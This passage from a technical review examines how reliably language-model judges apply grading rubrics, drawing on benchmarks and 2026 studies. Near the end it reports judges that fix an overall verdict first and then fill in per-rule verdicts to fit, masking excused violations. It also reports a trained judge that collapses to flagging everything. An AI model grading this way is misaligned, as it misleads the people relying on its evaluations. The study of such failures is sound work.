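which puts the 95% interval at roughly 0 to 18 points. If Gemini missed every pair that people missed, the interval narrows to about 3 to 15 points. People probably do apply the rubrics better than Gemini, but the sample can't show by how much. The model's own errors could account for almost none of the shortfall or for most of it. Reducing the margin to three points would take about 900 pairs, so people would have to grade most of the benchmark.

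The same 100 pairs are enough to show that the rubric matters. Switching from Gemini's rubrics to the human ones raised Gemini's accuracy by 29 points (margin of error about 12) and people's accuracy by 31 points (margin of error about 11). People using Gemini's rubrics did much worse than Gemini using the human ones.

The 8% that people missed is not necessarily irreducible ambiguity, because an annotator may have misread an answer, the label may be wrong, or the rubric may favour the answer that most people like less. Measuring ambiguity would require several people to give their own preferences on each pair, but these annotators applied someone else's checklist. A judge could in principle exceed the 92% that people achieved.

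### Why 85% is not a general ceiling

Zhang and colleagues attribute the plateau near 85% to irreducible ambiguity and execution errors, but they don't measure how much each contributes. The figure also comes from pairs chosen to mislead judges. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-OSS-120B, judging without a rubric, scored 55.2% on RubricBench and averaged 87.0% on three general benchmarks of answer pairs. Asking it to write its own rubric lowered its average on those easier benchmarks to 78.5%. A judge's accuracy and a rubric's value therefore both depend heavily on how the pairs were chosen.

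Selecting hard pairs can also select bad labels. *RankJudge* (2026), which describes a method of generating tests for judges, audited 120 randomly chosen answer pairs and found that the ambiguous and mislabelled ones were concentrated among the pairs that judges found hardest. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that mistakes in older test sets reappear unchanged in newer sets built from them. RubricBench reuses older pairs and favours difficult ones, so it is at risk of both problems, and some verdicts counted as errors may be correct.

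### An independent run, and another route to 83%

Sun and colleagues also repeated the main experiment with GPT-OSS-120B. The results were 55.2% with no rubric, 59.0% with the model's own rubric and 83.1% with the human rubric, all within about three points of the originals even though the prompts differed. With human rubrics, safety was again the easiest domain (92.5%) and chat the hardest (80.6%).

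Sun and colleagues then replaced the human rubrics with criteria learned from human choices. A model proposed criteria that would distinguish the preferred answer from the other in 36,591 answer pairs from HelpSteer3, a public collection. They used the pairs to learn a weight for each criterion and to train a small network to match criteria to requests. For a new request, the system retrieves six criteria from a bank of about a thousand. GPT-OSS-120B scored 82.8% on RubricBench with these criteria, almost the same as with the human rubrics, and four other judges scored between 77% and 82% without retraining. RubricBench draws partly on HelpSteer3, so the criteria may still reflect the tastes of the people who labelled that collection, even though Sun and colleagues removed overlapping text.

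Although the two kinds of rubric gave almost equal scores, they led to errors on mostly different pairs. GPT-OSS-120B was right with both on 798 pairs, with only the learned criteria on 152, with only the human rubric on 155, and with neither on 42. Of the 194 pairs it missed with the human rubric, it got 152 right with the learned criteria.

This overlap allows a rough check on the ambiguity explanation. If all the errors came from pairs whose labels were no more predictable than coin tosses, the judge would be expected to miss about 98 pairs with both rubrics. If every pair carried the same 17% risk of error, it would be expected to miss about 33 with both. The actual figure of 42 is much closer to 33, which is evidence against a large block of pairs that no rubric can predict. But the overlap could also be small because the two rubrics took opposite sides where people disagree. For example,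 if one answer is thorough and the other brief, the human rubric might favour thoroughness and the learned one brevity, so one of them would match the label whichever way people voted.

Some of the 152 pairs show that an expert rubric isn't always correct. In one, a user asked for a polite email saying that they had no partners yet and would follow up later. The human rubric rewarded completeness and led the judge to choose a long reply full of unrequested topics, while the label favoured the short one. In another, a request for fiction, the human rubric depended on whether the answer named a particular breakfast food. Both are specification errors in the rubric, and they remain even in the condition meant to supply a correct one. In a pair about Python, the judge made the mistake. The answers tied on the first six human criteria and A was slightly ahead on the seventh, but the judge chose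 B. A program that added up the verdicts would have avoided this error.

Sun and colleagues sorted the 42 pairs that the judge missed with both rubrics by cause. They attributed 18 to personal taste and 19 to limits on the judge's ability to do things such as check a chemistry calculation, judge code that has to be run, or notice whether a reply starts with a verb. They considered the other five likely labelling mistakes. However, one of those five, a maths pair, looks more like an execution error, because the judge's reasoning on the criteria favoured B but its final verdict was A. The counts also cover only about a fifth of the pairs missed with the human rubrics, so they can't show how the whole shortfall divides by cause.

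Later tests on RubricBench have mostly used generated rubrics. Sun and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 without a rubric (61.1%) and with its own (60.3%), but not with the human rubrics. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 write and repeatedly refine rubrics, with GPT-5 mini as the judge. They reached 59.8%, even after leaving out pairs whose two answers scored within 0.10 of each other. The judge in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), which can use tools while grading, scored 52.7% and 62.1% on two parts of the benchmark, with ties counted as errors. These October 2026 results show that generated rubrics remain a weak point, but not whether the strongest late-2026 models would score above 85% with the human rubrics.

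### Four ways of going wrong with a human rubric

Zhang and colleagues also examined the explanations judges gave for wrong verdicts under human rubrics. They describe four recurring patterns and illustrate each with one case, but don't count how often each occurs. They mainly blame how the judges applied the rubrics, but in at least two of the cases the rubric didn't contain enough information to pick a winner.

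The clearest mistake by a judge involved code for placing planets at random while keeping them far enough apart. The rubric required a complete replacement for one function. Answer A supplied it, while B offered a partial patch and a sketch of a different approach. The judge noted that B failed this requirement but still chose B for its better diagnosis and explanation. It had been told to compare the answers only on the rubric, so unless the rubric also covered explanation, this was an execution error.

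Language models do something similar when they grade mathematics. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compares model grades with expert grades of students' solutions, and in two of its example cases the judge named the student's key error but still gave too high a score. The judge needs to know how a failed requirement should affect the score, and to apply that knowledge, so better reading would not fix this.

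In the next case, a judge appeared to reweight the criteria. A user wanted a screenplay about an NFL quarterback playing badly against a winless college team. The rubric required a screenplay format and a real NFL quarterback. Answer A was a screenplay with an invented player. Answer B was not a screenplay, and it named a real quarterback but put him in college football. The judge decided that both failed the quarterback requirement, found that A met four of the five criteria, and chose A, although the human label favored B. The judge may have been too strict with B, which did name a real player. But the rubric had no rule for choosing between two answers that each break an essential requirement, and counting the criteria met is a reasonable way to use an unweighted list.

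Sometimes the rubric produces a tie. Two answers to a vague question about hydration both met every criterion. People preferred A, but the judge chose B because it fitted "healthy hydration practices" slightly better, a standard that isn't in the rubric. Zhang and colleagues class this as missing decision semantics, meaning that the rubric had no rule for breaking a tie. The judge went beyond its instructions, but it had to name a winner and had no basis in the rubric for choosing one. The rubric also didn't include whatever led people to prefer A. Allowing a tie would have kept the judge from inventing a standard, although strict scoring would still have counted the tie as an error.

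The remaining pattern is a failure to reject infeasible work. A user had asked for Java code to convert any SQL query into one for MongoDB, a different kind of database. That is unrealistic, and the rubric implied that a good answer would provide working code for a limited subset. Answer A attempted the conversion but did not compile. Answer B compiled but left the conversion as comments. The judge treated compiling as the central requirement and chose B, even though B did almost none of the requested work. The judge itself decided to give compiling that much weight, but the rubric only implied that an inadequate answer should be rejected, and a judge that must choose A or B cannot reject both.

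### When the rubric does not determine a winner

The water-supply notices show how easily this happens. Notice A does better on length and avoiding the false warning, and Notice B does better on the telephone number. With the original weights, A wins 7 points to 4. If the telephone number were worth 7 points instead of 3, B would win 8 to 7. Someone who had the five criteria but no weights could justify either choice.

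Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, turn this into a test. For each criterion $k$, let $x_k$ be +1 if A does better, −1 if B does better and 0 if they are equal. A rubric supports choosing A only if

$$w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\dots+w_Kx_K>0$$

for every set of weights $w_k$ that the rubric permits. If it permits any positive weights, A must be better on at least one criterion and worse on none. Whenever each answer has some advantage, the rubric alone supports no winner.

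Pan and colleagues first tested whether judges can follow this rule when they have no text to misread. They gave six open-weight models, without step-by-step reasoning, a list stating which answer was better on each of five criteria. They told the models to withhold a verdict if the criteria conflicted, and explicitly banned majority voting. All six models were right every time one answer was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, and every time the two were equal. When the criteria conflicted, the models still named a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 cases, depending on the model. Some of these choices changed when the answers swapped places, but all 577 that stayed the same favoured the answer that was better on more criteria, as the judge of the screenplay did.

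Reasoning almost eliminated the problem. In a larger grid of cases, three models with reasoning switched on broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgments. The screenplay judge's tendency to count may therefore be fixable if its rubric includes a rule and the judge reasons before answering.

Even a stronger model needs a stated rule for handling criteria that conflict. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol, a late-2026 model, the full text of short answers to arithmetic and similar problems, including 400 presentations in which the criteria conflicted. When the rule was stated, the model never named an unsupported winner. Without the rule, it named one in 176 of the 400, and in 119 of those it did not disclose the assumption behind its choice. Its verdicts on the individual criteria were mostly correct, so it understood the answers. The two conditions also used different output formats, which may account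 for part of the change, but the result is consistent with the RubricBench cases in which the judge had to supply its own way of deciding.

Simple rules for combining criterion scores can work well. In HUMAINE, a collection in which people scored two models on four criteria and named an overall winner, Pan and colleagues applied such rules directly to the human scores. One rule chose a winner only when the criteria didn't conflict. It settled 78% of 30,425 comparisons, and among the settled comparisons where the person had an overall preference, it contradicted that preference in 0.9%. A rule that gave all four criteria equal weight settled 88% and contradicted the person in 1.9%. So counting is often a good rule, provided the rubric's author has chosen it. The error rates are low partly because the same person supplied both the criterion scores and the overall choice, and may have adjusted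 one to fit the other.

The no-conflict rule predicted people's choices much less accurately from other people's scores than from their own. In MultiPref, another collection of human choices, four people compared each pair of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Pan and colleagues used the rule to predict 2,707 overall choices. It contradicted 0.6% of them when given the same person's scores on the three criteria, and 28.8% when given the average scores of the other three people. A program applied the rule perfectly both times, so the difference came entirely from whose scores it used. These criteria are much broader than the items in RubricBench, and people would probably disagree less about narrower ones.

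GPT-6.1-sol had the same difficulty on 23 MultiPref pairs where all four people agreed on each criterion but the criteria conflicted. The explicit rule required it to withhold a verdict every time, but it named a winner in 16 of 45 valid trials. In all 16, its own verdicts on the three criteria did not conflict. It had followed the rule correctly but judged at least one criterion differently from all four people.

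## Tests of single verdicts against human labels

A judge's preference accuracy depends on how well it decides each criterion and how it combines the results. To test the individual decisions separately, several studies show a judge one answer and one criterion, ask whether the answer meets it, and compare the verdict with a human label. On clearly worded criteria, the best judges now do about as well as people. But the labels often come partly from those same people, or from other models, which complicates the comparison.

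### Research reports and coding transcripts

RuVerBench, the test set introduced in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, contains 2,458 human-labelled items. In 1,615 of them, the judge reads a research report written by a language model, averaging about 7,100 tokens (words or pieces of words). In the other 843, it reads the full transcript of a model working on a software project, including commands and their results. These transcripts average 49,400 tokens.

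The researchers took their criteria from existing test sets and removed about 6% as ambiguous or impossible to verify. For example, nobody can check whether a report uses "the most up-to-date information" unless the task specifies a source or a date. They also removed criteria that depended on personal preference. Little irreducible ambiguity should remain, so most of a judge's mistakes on this set are execution errors.

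Two groups of people, one hired and one internal, labelled every item independently. They agreed on 90.4% of items, with a kappa of 0.81, and the researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence. The table shows balanced accuracy against the final labels.

| Grader | Research reports | Coding transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Hired annotators | 95.4% | 94.8% |
| Internal annotators | 93.6% | 86.2% |
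| Human reference (average of the two groups) | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the best judge on reports, is level with the human reference, and GPT-5.4, the best on transcripts, is about a point below it. A one-point difference on transcripts means little, because only 145 of the 843 coding items are unmet. The overall score averages four categories, two of which have only about 90 items each. If the unmet items are spread evenly, one more mistake on an unmet item in either small category lowers the overall score by about 0.8 points.

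The human average also combines two groups that scored very differently on coding. GPT-5.4 scored three points higher than the internal annotators and five points lower than the hired ones.

Both groups had an advantage over the judges because they helped to set the labels. Where they agreed, their answer became the label, so neither group could be wrong. Where they disagreed, exactly one of them was right, since each label is either "met" or "not met". Their average plain accuracy therefore had to be

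$$\frac{90.4\%+100\%}{2}=95.2\%$$

however the researchers settled the disagreements. If both groups made the same mistake, it became the label, and a judge that avoided the mistake lost credit. The hired annotators also received training and feedback on practice items, and both groups followed a detailed guideline, while the judges worked from a short prompt. A new annotator with only that prompt would probably score lower than the human reference.

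Judges differed much more on transcripts than on reports. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, was less than 7 points behind the best judge on reports but almost 18 behind on transcripts. Transcript length probably explains part of this difference, because the evidence for one criterion may be scattered across many commands, failed attempts and repairs. The researchers ran the leading commercial judges in April and May 2026, so newer models may do better.

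### Partial evidence and added requirements

The researchers also read the judges' explanations for wrong verdicts and found two main types of error. In one, the judge accepts partial evidence as meeting the whole criterion. For example, a criterion required one row of a table to give a study's title, F-test (a statistical test) and treatment of industry diversification. Qwen3.5-27B marked the criterion as met, although the row gave the market, period and main conclusion instead. GPT-5.4 made a similar mistake with a criterion about combining repetitive software tests. The coding model had combined only some of them, but GPT-5.4 overlooked the rest.

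In the other type of error, the judge adds a requirement that the rubric doesn't contain, as Claude Opus 4.7 did with the answer about GitHub's filters. A judge can also replace a requirement with one of its own. In one case, the criterion required Chinese output, but DeepSeek V4 Pro approved English because it matched the language of the user's request.

The same model can be too lenient on one task and too strict on another. GPT-5.4 often accepted partial reasoning in reports, but on coding transcripts it often treated optional conditions as mandatory. Making it stricter or more lenient on every task therefore can't correct all its errors.

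### When models settle the labels

*RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on a different task, deciding whether a chatbot followed one part of its instructions. Labeling all 3,486 items in the benchmark by hand would have cost too much, so the researchers used agreement between models to set the labels.

Four judge models from different companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1, graded each answer against its full list of criteria. Pan, Lin and colleagues discarded the criteria on which all four agreed and had the judges grade the rest again, one at a time. If the judges now agreed, the item went into the easy set, which has 2,034 items. If they still disagreed, two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the judges' explanations and each gave a ruling. The hard set consists of the 1,452 items on which the two rulings matched, and the researchers discarded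 the others.

The table shows balanced accuracy for some of the judges. Only four models took both tests.

| Judge | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 63.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| o3-mini | 87.2% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |
| o3 | not tested | 84.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not tested | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | not tested | 72.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not tested | 55.7% |

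o3 scored highest on the hard set, but it also helped write that set's answer key. Its lead of less than two points over Gemini 3 Pro could easily come from agreeing with its own earlier rulings. It may still be a good judge, since it was the most accurate single model, at 79.9%, on a separate set of disputed items with human labels.

The way items were selected also lowers some scores. The hard set includes only items on which the four original judges disagreed, so at least one judge was wrong on each item, and their average accuracy in the original grading can't exceed 75%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of those judges, so its near-chance score of 55.7% doesn't show that it performs near chance on ordinary criteria.

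To check the labels, two people graded a random sample of 160 items from across the benchmark. Their answers matched the labels on 85% of items, with a margin of error of about 5.5 points. A judge that always agreed with those people would therefore score about 85%, roughly what o3 scored on the hard set. The benchmark shows that GPT-4o is much weaker than o3 on difficult items, but we can't tell from it how many of o3's disagreements with the labels are real errors.

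Pan, Lin and colleagues also compared four judges on 13 types of criterion. Most of the judges had trouble with five types: keeping to a topic, following a required format, meeting general quality requirements, completing the task and staying in a role. Some weaknesses were specific to particular judges. GPT-4o was right on only 61.3% of criteria about the order of items, while GPT-OSS-120B was right on 94.7%, so a better judge can avoid most errors about order.

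Criteria about roles may be harder to fix. One example is whether an answer fits the persona of "a painfully shy 11 year old girl". All four judges did worse on such criteria than on style criteria in general, but people could also disagree about how shy the answer has to sound. Labels set by models don't record how people would disagree, so we can't use them to tell this disagreement apart from execution errors.

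### GPT-4.1, newer judges and physicians

OpenAI tested GPT-4.1, the grader for HealthBench, against 60,896 physician grades covering 29,511 judgments on 34 consensus criteria, which apply to many conversations. GPT-4.1 scored a macro-F1 of 0.709. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so a grader gains little by favouring the more common verdict. In October 2026, *Does the Citation Matter?* reported a score of 0.707 from a rerun on 3,000 of the judgments.

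*MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a method for training medical language models, reports another check against physicians, and this one also scores the physicians themselves. On the full set, the open-weight model Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698 as a judge, while the physicians scored 0.672. The comparison is fair because the judge and each physician were both measured against the individual grades of other physicians. Gemma is therefore slightly better than a typical physician at predicting another physician's verdict. Both scores are low partly because physicians often disagree with each other.

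The test covers only a small part of what the grader does in practice. In the audit of Google's medical summaries, 85% of the criteria were each written for a single conversation, and a judge's results on consensus criteria may not carry over to these. Compared with GPT-4.1, Gemma scored GPT-OSS-120B's answers 6.4 points lower on the consensus criteria but 6.9 points higher on HealthBench as a whole. The two graders agree with physicians about equally well on the consensus criteria but apply the conversation-specific ones quite differently, and this test can't show which grader is right. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer HealthBench Professional recommends another grader, GPT-5.4.

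In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) tested judges on criteria for particular conversations. They adapted 79 HealthBench conversations and their rubrics to Japanese medicine, for example by replacing foreign emergency numbers. Two physicians graded each answer and the researchers settled disagreements, which produced 997 labels. Of the nine judge configurations compared on a balanced form of F1, Qwen3.8-27B without step-by-step reasoning scored highest, at 0.851, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.850. GPT-6.1-Sol, also a strong late-2026 model, came last with 0.795, so greater general ability does not guarantee better verdicts.

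All nine judge configurations scored above 0.756, the physicians' agreement with one another. But the judges were compared with settled labels, and the physicians with each other. When Hisada and colleagues compared the physicians with the settled labels too, the physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898, higher than any judge. Those scores are inflated because the physicians' own grades helped to produce the labels, as in RuVerBench. A physician who had no part in the labelling would probably score between 0.756 and 0.898, as all nine judges did.

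### Legal answers, essays and biology

Agreement is lower in a test on Chinese law. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LEXRUBRIC*, had three legal experts grade six models' answers to 50 questions, using criteria that experts had written to be separate and answerable with yes or no. The judge, Qwen3.6-27B, agreed with an individual expert on 79.4% of criteria on average, with a kappa of 0.59. We can't tell from these figures alone how many of the disagreements are the judge's mistakes, because the experts may also have disagreed with each other.

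*Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND study by Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), mostly measured whole scores instead of single verdicts. It compared models with experts on school essays, biology answers, attempts to order DNA through a supplier's software, and responses to harmful requests. The simplest of the five methods, one call with the whole rubric, generally produced the scores closest to the experts'. With this method, GPT-4.1's scores differed from the experts' by an average of 13% of the scale on essays and 12% on biology answers.

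Dev and colleagues also recruited three people without expert training for each of those two tasks. After adjusting for differences between individual graders, GPT-4.1's error was 3 percentage points smaller than the non-experts' on essays and 1.5 points smaller on biology, though the biology difference could be due to chance. The groups were small and the models are now old, so the study gives only modest evidence that a judge can replace non-expert graders. It doesn't show that a judge can replace experts, because their scores served as the standard.

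### How small errors add up

Even an accurate judge often makes at least one mistake on a long rubric. Suppose each verdict has a 94.7% chance of being right, the best score on RuVerBench's research reports, and errors on different criteria are independent. The probability that six verdicts are all right is

$$0.947^6\approx 72\%$$

If errors are independent, a judge with GPT-5.4's 89.4% accuracy on coding transcripts gets all six verdicts on an answer right 51% of the time. Comparing two answers on six criteria takes twelve verdicts, and at 94.7% accuracy per verdict, all twelve are right only 52% of the time.

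Errors may not be independent, because a judge that misreads one passage can get several criteria wrong. If all six verdicts were always right or wrong together, they would all be right 94.7% of the time. If the judge never made two errors on the same answer, 6 × 5.3%, or about 32%, of answers would contain an error, and 68% would have none. The 72% figure, which assumes independent errors, is therefore close to the worst case.

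Repeating the grading won't necessarily reveal the errors, because a consistent judge will repeat many of its mistakes. When Tkachenko and colleagues ran GPT-5 mini eight times on the same items, its verdicts agreed with each other on 97.2% of criteria.

The effect of an error depends on how the test uses the verdicts. In a test like GDP.pdf, where an answer must meet every criterion, a single false "not met" fails a perfect answer. With six criteria and 94.7% accuracy on each, 28% of perfect answers would fail. Under weighted scoring, an answer loses only the points for the misjudged criterion, and the result of a comparison between two answers may not change.

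### Why the right answer can still win

Notice A beat Notice B by 7 points to 4, so a mistake changes the winner only if it shifts the difference by more than 3 points. Only three of the ten possible single mistakes do: missing the day and hours in Notice A, wrongly finding a false warning in Notice A, and overlooking the false warning in Notice B. The other seven leave A ahead.

If errors are independent and each verdict is 94.7% accurate, all ten verdicts are right 58% of the time, but A wins about 87% of the time. Two mistakes can also offset each other. If the judge wrongly requires both notices to say how many litres of water to store, each loses 2 points and the gap stays the same. An added requirement distorts a comparison less when the judge applies it to both answers.

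A mistaken verdict is much more likely to change which answer is preferred when the two answers' scores are close. Suppose a rubric has six equally weighted criteria, and one answer meets all six while the other meets five. The judge gives twelve verdicts, and a mistake on any one of seven of them would produce a tie. A test made up of closely matched answers will therefore have more wrong preferences than one with clear winners, even if the judge's verdicts are equally accurate on both tests.

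Averaging over many answers similarly protects comparisons between models. In the legal test, the judge disagreed with individual experts on about a fifth of criteria, but it ranked pairs of models in the same order as the experts 90% of the time. Each model's score combined verdicts on 50 questions, and the full benchmark averages 19 criteria per question, so scattered errors could cancel out. The experts' rankings also came from rubric scores, so this result doesn't show which model they would have preferred overall.

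### Accurate verdicts and wrong preferences

Judges can do well on single criteria and still choose the wrong answer. *MeditronFO* also reports that Gemma-4-31B agreed with clinicians on 76% of 576 pairs of medical answers, or 86% excluding ties. The set included only pairs on which every clinician who voted gave the same verdict. Clinicians might still disagree about some of these pairs, because 402 had only two votes and two people often agree by chance. Gemma also had no rubric for these choices, so its errors may come from valuing different qualities than the clinicians did, as well as from misreading the answers.

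RubricBench is more informative because its judges had human rubrics. With those rubrics, people picked the labelled winner in 92% of the sampled pairs, and Gemini picked it in 83%. Small errors adding up across criteria can't explain this gap on their own. If Gemini and people were equally accurate on each criterion and combined their verdicts in the same way, these errors would lower both scores by about the same amount.

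The gap could arise because RubricBench's misleading answers cause more verdict errors than RuVerBench's items do, or because Gemini is worse at turning verdicts into a choice. It may also be much smaller than 9 points, given the sample size. Deciding between these explanations would require human labels for every criterion on the RubricBench pairs, as well as for the winner.

Even a judge that got every verdict right would fail to match some human preferences when the rubric is incomplete or doesn't determine a winner. Near-human accuracy on clear criteria therefore supports using a judge to check specific requirements, such as whether a report includes a particular figure. A developer who wants the judge to choose between whole answers also needs to test it on those choices.

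## Experiments that change how the rubric is presented to the judge

Researchers can test a judge without human labels, which are expensive and sometimes wrong, by presenting the same answer and criteria in different ways and checking whether the verdicts change. Suppose a judge passes Notice A on storing water when that is the only criterion in the call, but fails it when the call contains all five. The notice can't both meet and miss the criterion, so one of the verdicts is an execution error. The test doesn't show which verdict is wrong, and it can't detect mistakes that the judge makes both times.

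### Fifty-seven rules, separately and together

*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of presenting 57 rules to a judge. The researchers based the rules on the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, and shortened each to a heading, such as "Be warm" or "Do not encourage self-harm". Six judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, read 500 exchanges between a user and a chatbot. For each exchange, the judge received all 57 rules in one call and decided whether the chatbot's answer violated any of them. In 57 other calls, it received one rule at a time.

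The judge could answer "yes" (the answer violates the rules), "unsure" or "no", which count as 1, ½ and 0. An answer that violates one rule violates the set, so a consistent judge's verdict on the whole set equals the highest of its verdicts on the single rules:

$$Y_C(s)=\max_{c_i\in C}Y_{c_i}(s)$$

Here $s$ is the exchange, $C$ is the set of rules and $c_i$ is a single rule. The inconsistency rate is the share of exchanges on which the two sides differ. The rate was roughly 10% to 30%, depending on the judge, with two rules picked at random, and 40% to 80% with all 57 rules.

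Some of that growth occurs because a longer list of rules gives the judge more chances to disagree with itself. Suppose each rule has an independent 2% chance that the judge finds a violation in the separate call but not in the joint one. At least one such disagreement would then occur in 4% of exchanges with two rules and 68% of exchanges with 57. A high inconsistency rate therefore doesn't mean that the judge changes its verdict on most rules.

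Random variation explains little of the gap. Liao and colleagues ran every call five times and compared the inconsistency rate $I$ with $B$, the average rate at which two runs of the same procedure disagree. If $f_j$ is the probability that the joint call returns verdict $j$, and $m_j$ the probability that the highest separate verdict is $j$, then for each exchange the expected values satisfy

$$I=B+\tfrac12\sum_j (f_j-m_j)^2$$

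Suppose the joint call returns "no" in 80% of runs and "yes" in 20%, while the highest separate verdict is "yes" in 90% and "no" in 10%. The two procedures then disagree 74% of the time. Repeated runs of the same procedure disagree 25% of the time on average, so the other 49 points come from the difference between the procedures. In the experiment, $B$ stayed low and nearly constant as the list grew, while $I$ rose. Taking the majority verdict of the five runs barely changed the inconsistency rate.

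### More lenient in company

Between 65% and 79% of the rules showed a statistically significant change in how often the judge found a violation. For almost all of these rules, the judge found fewer violations when it saw the full list.

In one exchange, a parent asked whether it was safe to give a ten-year-old melatonin for sleep, and wanted a plain answer without a lecture about consulting doctors. The chatbot called it generally safe for short-term use, gave a dose, and said that in the parent's place it would probably try melatonin for a few weeks. Given only the rule "Provide information without giving regulated advice", Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation and cited the dose and the personal recommendation. Given all 57 rules, it considered the same two points but weighed them differently. It noted that the answer didn't urge the parent to consult a paediatrician, and found no violation.

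The judges reasoned very little about other rules in the joint call. In one conversation, a passenger who felt "a bit buzzed" asked whether to take over the driving from her drunker husband, and the chatbot told her to do it immediately. When GPT-OSS-120B was given only the rule against facilitating illicit behaviour, it reasoned at length that this reply encouraged drink-driving. With the full list, it dismissed the same rule in a few words because the reply was "encouraging safe behavior". Gemma-4-31B wrote an average of about 1,600 tokens of reasoning per joint call, or 28 per rule.

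But the stricter verdict isn't always better. A user who felt that nothing was real wanted proof of being alive, and the chatbot's suggestions included lightly touching the back of the throat with a toothbrush handle to trigger the gag reflex. Given only the rule "Try to prevent imminent real-world harm", Gemma went back and forth before finding a violation. Given the full list, it found none, and many people would agree. A judge that receives a single rule may be more likely to find a violation because the question suggests that something is wrong.

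Rules can also legitimately qualify each other. The list contains both "Be concise and conversational" and "Be thorough but efficient", so a long answer to a complicated question may break the first rule read alone but comply with the two read together. Many of the largest changes involved style rules like these. Liao and colleagues accept that courts read the parts of a statute together, but they object that a language-model judge does this silently and may soften a rule that was meant to be absolute.

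The original Model Spec ranks its rules, and users can't override the top 20. When Liao and colleagues restored the ranks, inconsistency fell for three judges, rose for two and stayed about the same for one. Even when they ignored missed violations of lower-ranked rules, every judge was inconsistent on more than 20% of exchanges. A judge can't justify those inconsistencies by balancing a rule against minor ones, although some of the separate verdicts may have been too strict.

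### Prompts, training and rewritten rules

Liao and colleagues tried three prompts for the joint call. The plain prompt asked only whether the answer violated any rule. The second told the judge to go through the rules one by one before answering. The third required it to write a verdict on every rule before the overall verdict. The table shows the inconsistency rates.

| Judge | Plain | Told to check each rule | Required to list verdicts |
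|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-32B | 75.1% | 72.4% | 65.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 72.0% | 66.3% | 72.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 62.8% | 51.2% | 47.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.6% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 44.2% | 38.2% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.6% | 41.2% | 40.0% |

Compared with the plain prompt, requiring a list helped three judges, hurt two and made no difference to Gemma, so a developer who relies on prompting needs to test it on each judge. No prompt brought any judge below 38%, so the developer can also expect a large gap to remain.

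Training reduced inconsistency more. Liao and colleagues trained Gemma with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its joint verdict matched the highest of the untrained model's separate verdicts. On exchanges it had not trained on, inconsistency fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. The training changed 36.4% of its joint verdicts but only 3.7% of its separate ones, and its reasoning in joint calls grew to about 2,200 tokens.

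However, the reward measured only consistency. Liao and colleagues point out that they could just as well have trained the separate verdicts to match the joint ones. The same method also made a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, much more consistent, but afterwards the model answered "yes" to almost every joint call. This can only reduce inconsistency if the separate verdicts include at least one violation in most exchanges. Nearly every answer violates at least one of the 57 strict readings, so a judge that finds a violation in every answer looks consistent but is useless for telling good answers from bad.

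The third remedy, a procedure called RuleForge, changes the rules and keeps the judge the same. One language model rewrites the rules while another searches for exchanges on which judges given different instructions disagree about them. A penalty discourages rewrites that depart from the rules' original intent. Liao and colleagues ran the procedure ten times and kept the two rule sets with the highest training scores. On 500 new exchanges, these rule sets changed 17.8% and 21.4% of cases from inconsistent to consistent and about 4% from consistent to inconsistent, for net gains of roughly 14 and 17 percentage points.

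Both sets added rules about which rules take priority, which probably accounts for some of the gain. One set puts the user's explicit instructions first and the safety and legal rules second. Taken literally, this order would let a user cancel the rule against facilitating crime just by asking, which OpenAI's own ranking forbids. The automatic check of intent gave the set a perfect score, and Liao and colleagues consider the order a valid reading of an unranked list. They recommend that people check every rewritten set.

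### Does a stated rule stop judges from overruling themselves?

When these judges had to list their verdicts, the overall verdict almost always equalled the highest one listed. That seems to conflict with RubricBench, where a judge noted that an answer failed a requirement but chose it anyway.

An obvious difference is that Liao and colleagues told their judges how to combine the verdicts, with any "yes" making the overall verdict "yes". RubricBench's judges had no such instruction, and choosing between two answers that each fail some criterion is harder than checking a list for a single "yes". The experiment by Pan, Xia and colleagues also supports this explanation, since GPT-6.1-sol named unsupported winners only when it had no explicit rule.

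But a judge can also get a perfect match by forming an overall impression first and then filling in the list to fit. In an exchange about aiming a light at an aircraft, Muse-Glimmer-30B's reasoning ends with "I think overall no violation. I'll output all no". In the melatonin case, the summary of Claude Haiku 5.5's reasoning shows that it concluded there were no major violations before working through the 57 rules. If this is common, the stated rule doesn't stop judges from excusing a violation. They do it in the verdict on the single rule instead of in the final decision, so a reader checking the arithmetic won't see it.

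Liao and colleagues can't separate these explanations, because their judges listed verdicts only under the prompt that also stated the rule. A direct test would ask for the list both with and without the rule, and compare each listed verdict with the one from a separate call. Until someone runs that test, the safest conclusion is only that stating the rule makes the final verdict follow from the listed verdicts, which may still be wrong.

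### Interference on ordinary rubrics

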